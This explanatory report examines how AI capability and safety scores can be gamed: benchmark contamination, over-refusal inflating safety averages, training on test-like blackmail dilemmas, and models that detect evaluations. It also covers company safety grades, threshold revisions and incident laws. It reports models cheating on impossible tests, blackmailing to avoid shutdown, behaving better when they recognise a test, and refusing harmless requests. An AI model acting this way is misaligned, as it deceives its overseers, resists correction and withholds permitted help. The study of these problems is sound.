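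Reiter describes a 2025 study in which Zhong and colleagues deliberately set impossible tasks, using contradictory tests such as one requiring the same calculation to equal both 4 and 5. A model can pass only by cheating, for example by changing what "equals" means in the program. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. The developer may not have wanted this behaviour, but it could still raise the published score on an ordinary benchmark.

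### New rules and retired benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks. According to Tessl, these include a held-out set and a set from commercial software, which should be harder for models to memorise.

On the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks as well, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have passed some of them from memory, but some also had lax tests that accepted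 incomplete fixes.

Private test sets reduce contamination but make errors like these harder for outsiders to find. They are also not completely secret if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can see the questions sent to the model.

Arena announced rule changes in its reply to Singh and colleagues. It would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. By September 2026, the ranking showed one newly added Google model as "preliminary", according to IT之家.

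The provisional label should reduce the effect of luck, but a developer can avoid the label by testing exactly ten variants. With a typical error of 10 points, testing ten variants still gives an expected gain of 15 points, compared with 20 for 27 variants. Fresh votes also don't correct for a variant designed to please voters. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time, but Arena announced neither.

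### Progress outside the benchmarks

While developers were gaming the rankings, AI models also became much more capable, including at work that no benchmark covered. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, AI agents inspected the software, ran tests and studied failed attempts to find out which tasks were broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of them. OpenAI says that checks like this were until recently too costly or impractical at this scale.

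No leaderboard had scored the agents on this job, so they probably did not succeed by memorising benchmark answers. However, the evidence comes from a company describing its own product, and a single project cannot show how much of the rise in published scores was real. Reiter wants researchers to measure how much AI helps people in their actual work, for example by testing whether it makes software developers more productive. He says such experiments are still very rare.

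## Published safety tests of AI models

AI developers publish safety scores for the same models they enter on capability leaderboards. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that safety scores already influence leaderboards, marketing and decisions to release a model. A developer can therefore gain from a better score even if its model has not become safer, and the developer often runs the test itself.

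### What the tests report

The safety benchmark HarmBench has 400 prompts that ask for something harmful, such as help with a cybercrime. An AI judge marks each reply, and the model's score is the share of prompts it refused. Other benchmarks test whether a model tells the truth, or whether it answers harmless questions that only look dangerous. Some have the model act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, and record whether it misbehaves.

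Developers publish many safety scores in system cards. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' blog post about their study says the card for Anthropic's Fable 5 includes scores for refusals and for safety as an agent. The developer decides which tests to run, which version of the model to test and which results to publish. *EvalSafetyGap* treats a system card as good evidence of the procedure the developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Developers use different judges, assume different kinds of attackers and allow them different numbers of attempts.

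The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. A developer that allows one attempt per request will correctly report a failure rate of 2%, and one that allows 50 will correctly report 64%, even though their models may be equally safe.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, usually with prepared prompts. For 79%, the main result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm. Yu and colleagues warn that such fixed metrics invite gaming, citing Goodhart's and Campbell's laws.

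A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind by its share of real queries. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm on one benchmark and 84.8% of sexual prompts, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual prompts. But sexual requests made up 5.93% of a sample of real queries, and requests about self-harm only 0.05%. The model would therefore fail on self-harm in about one query in 90,000 and on sexual content in about one in 110, a difference of roughly 800 times. The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs. The calculation also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sex.

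Leaderboard scores are harder to interpret when they combine several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. Four test whether models refuse harmful requests, and on three of those four the average pass rate was 92–94%. Almost every model passed almost every item, so these three could barely distinguish one model from another. Models may really have become better at refusing such requests, or developers may have trained them on similar prompts.

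HarmBench still distinguished between the models, with an average pass rate of 67%. But Stewart and colleagues found that its items do not measure a single tendency to refuse. Their statistical analysis predicted the results better when it gave each AI model three separate abilities instead of one: for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

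How much a developer can raise its score by fixing a problem depends on how many items test for it. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues could use, 100 concern copyright and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that failed every chemical and biological item but passed everything else would score 86%, while one that failed only the copyright items would score 75%, although most people would consider the second much safer. A developer that wanted a higher score would therefore gain more by working on copyright first.

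### Scores that rise with general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. If more capable models automatically score better on a safety benchmark, a developer can report progress on safety just by training a larger model.

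The study began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common-sense reasoning. It put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so the study used it as a single capability score.

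They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse on safety. If five models had the same order in both rankings except that the top two swapped places, the correlation would be 90%.

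Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences were closely correlated with models' general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. As measures of safety, the two benchmarks therefore added little to what capability benchmarks already measured.

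Both benchmarks measure which answers people or AI judges like, so it isn't surprising that they favour capable models. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the safety gain is false, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues accept this, and add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They were concerned that researchers and developers could take credit for safety work that had made no difference. The correlations show that developers could have done this, but not that any did so deliberately.

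Capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which might help someone design a weapon when the much weaker GPT-2 could not. A benchmark on which more capable models always look safer may miss this kind of risk. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. Their own figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of its current size.

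### Refusing too much

A model can do well on many safety benchmarks by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied this with methods from educational testing. They gave 192 models more than 5,000 prompts from eight safety benchmarks, treating the models as pupils and the prompts as exam questions.

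In their formula, the probability of a safe answer is σ(a × (θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering safely. If its ability is one unit higher and a is 2, the chance is 88%.

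The researchers estimated each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks, then looked for patterns across them. One general "safety ability" explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three abilities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests (correlation 0.89). The same models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77.

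Five of these eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one rewards answering harmless ones, so a model can raise its average score by being unhelpful. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would average 81.7% over those six benchmarks. A model that refuses everything would average 83.3%, because it would score 100% on five and zero on the sixth.

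Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a combined score this way, but they did not investigate why any developer had made its models strict or lenient, so their study does not show that developers have used blanket refusal to game scores. Customers also won't pay for a chatbot that refuses to help them. A small increase in strictness would drive away fewer customers and might still move a model up a close ranking. Reporting the two kinds of refusal separately would make the change visible.

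### Training on cases like the test

The best evidence from a developer's own conduct comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas. Each model had a goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop this behavior.

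The researchers first tried training on cases like the test, which they call an obvious first step. They generated tens of thousands of such dilemmas, collected responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. They measured the result on three test dilemmas, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour in the test |
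|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with responses that avoided misbehaviour | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with responses that also explained the model's values | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on test-like dilemmas almost eliminated misbehaviour in the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall. A developer that trains this way can mislead the public with its published score and also lose a way of noticing the problem itself.

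Other training carried over to new situations. The model in the last row of the table was trained to advise people facing an ethical dilemma, and was never in the dilemma itself. This took about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of test-like cases, and the model also did better in an older version of the company's audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

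In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These documents looked nothing like the test, so the model is less likely to have improved by recognising familiar cases. The contrast resembles the one between the teacher bonuses in India and Kenya, where only the Indian pupils also improved in subjects that carried no bonus.

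Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the test fell to nearly zero, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. This is a documented case of a developer improving a test result much more than the behaviour the test was meant to measure. It counts as gaming in its effect, although Kutasov and colleagues present it as an early attempt to fix a real problem, and nothing in their account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

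They also defend training directly on a test when the problem is narrow, such as a single known trick for getting around a model's safeguards, because the test then covers most of what needs fixing. Such training is a problem when a few cases stand for a much wider kind of behaviour, as the blackmail dilemma does. An outsider who saw only a near-zero rate of blackmail could not tell which kind of training had produced it. The evidence that settled the question came from audits that Anthropic designed and ran, and whose results it chose to publish.

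Developers can also train on test material by accident, the same contamination that affects capability benchmarks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, who suspects that companies may be training on a benchmark if everyone scores 95% on it. He was talking about tests of cybersecurity skills. A high score alone could equally mean that the test has become easy.

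### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can change a published score even if the developer is honest and has built nothing like Volkswagen's test-detecting software. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it detects a test. If it detects 60% of test cases, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4%. If the next version detects 90%, the measured rate will fall to 1%. The published results will show a fourfold improvement, although both versions misbehave equally often in ordinary use.

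OpenAI said in late 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already affected alignment test results.

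The ability also seems to have spread quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a lab called Neo Research found the ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one scenario, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. If these models' safety scores improved over the same months, some of the improvement could have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

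But awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its results, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

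*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's models faced a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This may still be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the supposed purpose matters most, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days.

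Developers' efforts to correct misbehaviour could make this problem worse. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can favour cheating that it misses.

The most direct check is to compare test results with the model's behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two. But normally only the developer has the records of real use, so outsiders have to rely on the developer for those as well as for the test results.

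Outsiders may still be able to detect some changes in behaviour from a model's answers alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible during a test, sometimes on every prompt and sometimes only on certain ones. They then checked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones. This check caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious on only some prompts, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious on every prompt, because they looked like ordinary strict models. Comparing a model's result with its own past results caught 84% of that group.

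The researchers also collected fresh answers from 16 online services. Comparing these with earlier answers correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A similar comparison could reveal that a developer had submitted one version for testing and released another, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. However, the cautious models in this study were only following an instruction. The researchers did not test a model trained to evade the checks, which could be much harder to catch.

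### Tests by outsiders

Outside testing removes the developer's control over what to publish, but testers may still depend on the developer for access. According to Axios, developers give outside testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, and some testers now get days to study a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes harsh results may worry about being denied access to later models.

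The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. By early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, runs new models on them and says it publishes every result. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The table gives three of the tracker's newest results, where lower numbers are better.

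| Model | Attacks that got past chemical safeguards | Attacks that got past biological safeguards | Runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of getting past the chemical safeguards at least once would be about 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% for Gemini 4 Neon. With 100 attempts, the chances would be 76% and over 99%. The ranking stays the same, but the difference matters less against a persistent attacker.

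Real attempts to break a model's safeguards are not independent, because some people are much better at it than others. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts, but about three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. A single failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from any particular user.

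Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the companies it tests. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" (another name for a system card). One of its founders, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in the table, which may only mean that they are better protected. Gray Swan has published an independence policy, but readers cannot check whether the private items are fair to every developer.

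The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran a test in which the developers had no such role. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and released to the public in November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. GAO chose the four most widely used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The tester sought help with a bombing in one scenario and with an attack on the electrical grid in the other.

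All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards responded, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but GAO got past them every time. It checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The platforms used existing information but assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny.

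GAO's result is compatible with low failure rates on published benchmarks, because a safeguard that stops 98% of single attempts can still fail against a skilled person who has hours to keep trying. A system card that reports the 98% figure is accurate, but readers would be wrong to conclude from it that the model will not help an attacker.

The covert test resembles the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's diesels, because the testers examined the product that customers use and its makers could not prepare for the test. It is much less useful for comparing companies. Four platforms and two scenarios are too few to estimate how often safeguards fail, and every platform got the same overall result. GAO also labelled the platforms A to D in its results instead of naming them, so developers have no public score to improve, but customers cannot use the results to choose a safer product.

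## AI company grades, danger thresholds and incident reports

Some safety indicators apply to an AI company, whereas benchmarks and covert tests apply to a particular model. Outside groups grade the company's safety practices, the company publishes thresholds at which it will treat its models as dangerous, and some American states require it to report serious incidents. All three rely heavily on what the company discloses.

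### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a widely reported set of grades for AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for action against extreme risks from AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

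| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The evidence is mainly public documents, along with a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices.

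Four companies received a lower letter grade than in winter and only Meta received a higher one, but some of these changes mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. A rise of 0.12 in any one domain would have been enough, which is less than half the step from C to C+. (The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage but a C on the scorecard.) The method also changed slightly, with a new panel member and new indicators for real-world incidents and military use.

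xAI's fall is easier to connect to its conduct. Reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time, so its lower grade may partly reflect missing information.

### Grades for documents and for conduct

A company could satisfy some of the 37 indicators by publishing a document, signing a pledge or making a statement, but others would require it to change how it works or how its models behave. The table sorts them based on the institute's definitions.

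| Domain | Mainly publishing, signing or stating | Mainly conduct or results |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Disclosing how testers draw out dangerous capabilities | Dangerous-capability tests; trials of how much AI helps people do harm; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | None | Four safety benchmarks; protection against removing safeguards; watermarking; privacy; record on serious incidents; military use |
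| Safety frameworks | Identifying risks; analysing them; treating them; assigning responsibility for them | None |
| Existential safety | Strategy for extreme risks | Monitoring of AI used inside the company; safety research; support for outside research |
| Governance and accountability | Publishing a whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy | Legal structure; treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | Instructions given to models; description of intended behaviour; report to the G7; EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; the institute's survey; statement on superintelligence; leaders' statements on extreme risk | Reporting incidents to governments; lobbying on safety laws |

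By this count, 16 indicators depend mainly on documents and statements, and 21 on conduct or results. Some could go in either group. For example, signing the EU code brings further work, and a company needs a testing method before it can describe one.

Each domain counts equally toward the overall score, however many indicators it contains. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, got a D for information sharing and a D− for safety frameworks, partly because it has not published a framework. If it matched Anthropic's B+ and B− in those two domains, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to about 1.6. That would move it from a D− to a D+ and put it ahead of Meta, mostly for publishing and signing more.

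The reviewers would not necessarily reward this. They gave little credit to companies that had signed safety commitments without publishing a framework, and one called the commitments "generic". They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could also weight indicators within a domain as they liked, which makes it hard for a company to calculate how a new document would affect its grade but has the disadvantage that readers cannot calculate it either.

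The Future of Life Institute lists ways on the index's web page for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Several would take more than that. For example, one is for OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override their safety advisers, which would be a real change even if the company made it only for a better grade.

There is little evidence that the index has influence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said its survey was affecting discussions inside companies and pointed to the number that now take part. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and one of the easiest to satisfy. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. The panel includes prominent advocates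 of stronger action on AI risk, so its grades partly reflect their view of what a responsible company should do. Both points concern what the index measures. There is no public evidence that a company has gamed it.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A danger threshold in a safety framework is usually a capability, such as the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. The index's reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, which makes it the easiest to examine.

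Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the thresholds. The board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's own specialists assess the models. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how the company should respond.

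These decisions are subject to some checks. At least 200 employees must receive each full risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a reviewer could complete it without asking whether the model was safe.

Anthropic has sometimes responded to a missed requirement by relaxing it. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. It had also failed to design some tests to show a required safety margin. It replaced that requirement with a more general one because nobody could measure the margin reliably.

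In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put a stricter set of safeguards into effect, it narrowed their security requirements to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic published them, but each change made the standard easier to meet and required no outside approval.

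Anthropic also grades its own progress on safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with the outsiders'. This may well be a real achievement, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result.

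### The promise to pause

The most disputed revision concerns what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind its models. The original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

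Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry. The strongest safeguards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The current version still commits the company to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Elsewhere it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

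In the current policy, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers setting the pace, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also attributed the change to thresholds that had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments.

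Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intention. Defining them that way would have been a clear case of gaming. Instead, the company openly weakened its promise, so nobody who read the new policy was misled.

People who had relied on the old promise were less forgiving. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if its rivals did not match them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

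The index's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". They noted that OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet the panel gave Anthropic a B− for its framework, the highest grade in that domain. A single letter grade cannot show when a framework becomes more detailed but its central promise gets weaker.

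### A speed-up of 1.97

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Anthropic revised the second test twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the rate of progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made it much faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI kept it at the old pace, then AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not have been crossed.

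Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect when AI starts improving itself faster and faster, and steady progress does not fit that description. But both changes excluded a reading that would have made the threshold easier to cross, at a time when its models were getting closer to it. In February the company had already said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of its research threshold.

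METR, an outside testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

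The public statement was accurate, but the uncertainty was much larger than the 0.03 that separated 1.97 from the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its public findings in November that Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold, though she stresses that this is her own opinion (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

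METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is credible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to rivals, but the public has to take METR's conclusion on trust.

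On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company act on expectations. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

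The declaration is evidence that a developer will not always find a reason to stay below its own threshold. However, crossing the threshold now has milder consequences than under the original policy. Anthropic plans stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review, but it does not have to stop training unless one of its conditions about competitors applies.

### Incident reports under three state laws

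Laws can take some of these decisions away from companies. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three are aimed mainly at large frontier developers, which in New York means those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Under California's law, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

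- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
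- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York requires a report within 72 hours and sets the same maximum fine for a first violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above New York's $500 million revenue threshold, so the embarrassment of breaking the law may matter more than the fine.

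The developer is normally the first to decide whether an event belongs in one of these categories, much as police officers decide how to record an attack. The fourth category leaves the most room for reclassification because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. If an AI agent working on a company's software switched off the system that records its actions, the company could decide that the agent made a mistake rather than acting deceptively, that the event was part of a test, or that it did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Any of these could be true, and any would remove the duty to report. The company also has some influence over when it "discovers" an incident, which is when the time allowed for reporting begins.

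As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly accused a developer of misclassifying an incident. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because California's law is less than a year old and exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so customers will not be able to compare companies by their reports. This reduces the temptation to hide incidents, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a missing report.

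The law also leaves out many of the events that could give early warning. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content. A lapse like this would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California unless it harmed somebody. As with refinery explosions, the incidents that do count are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low.

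According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could look for incidents that the company should have reported but didn't, as English police inspectors did with recorded calls.

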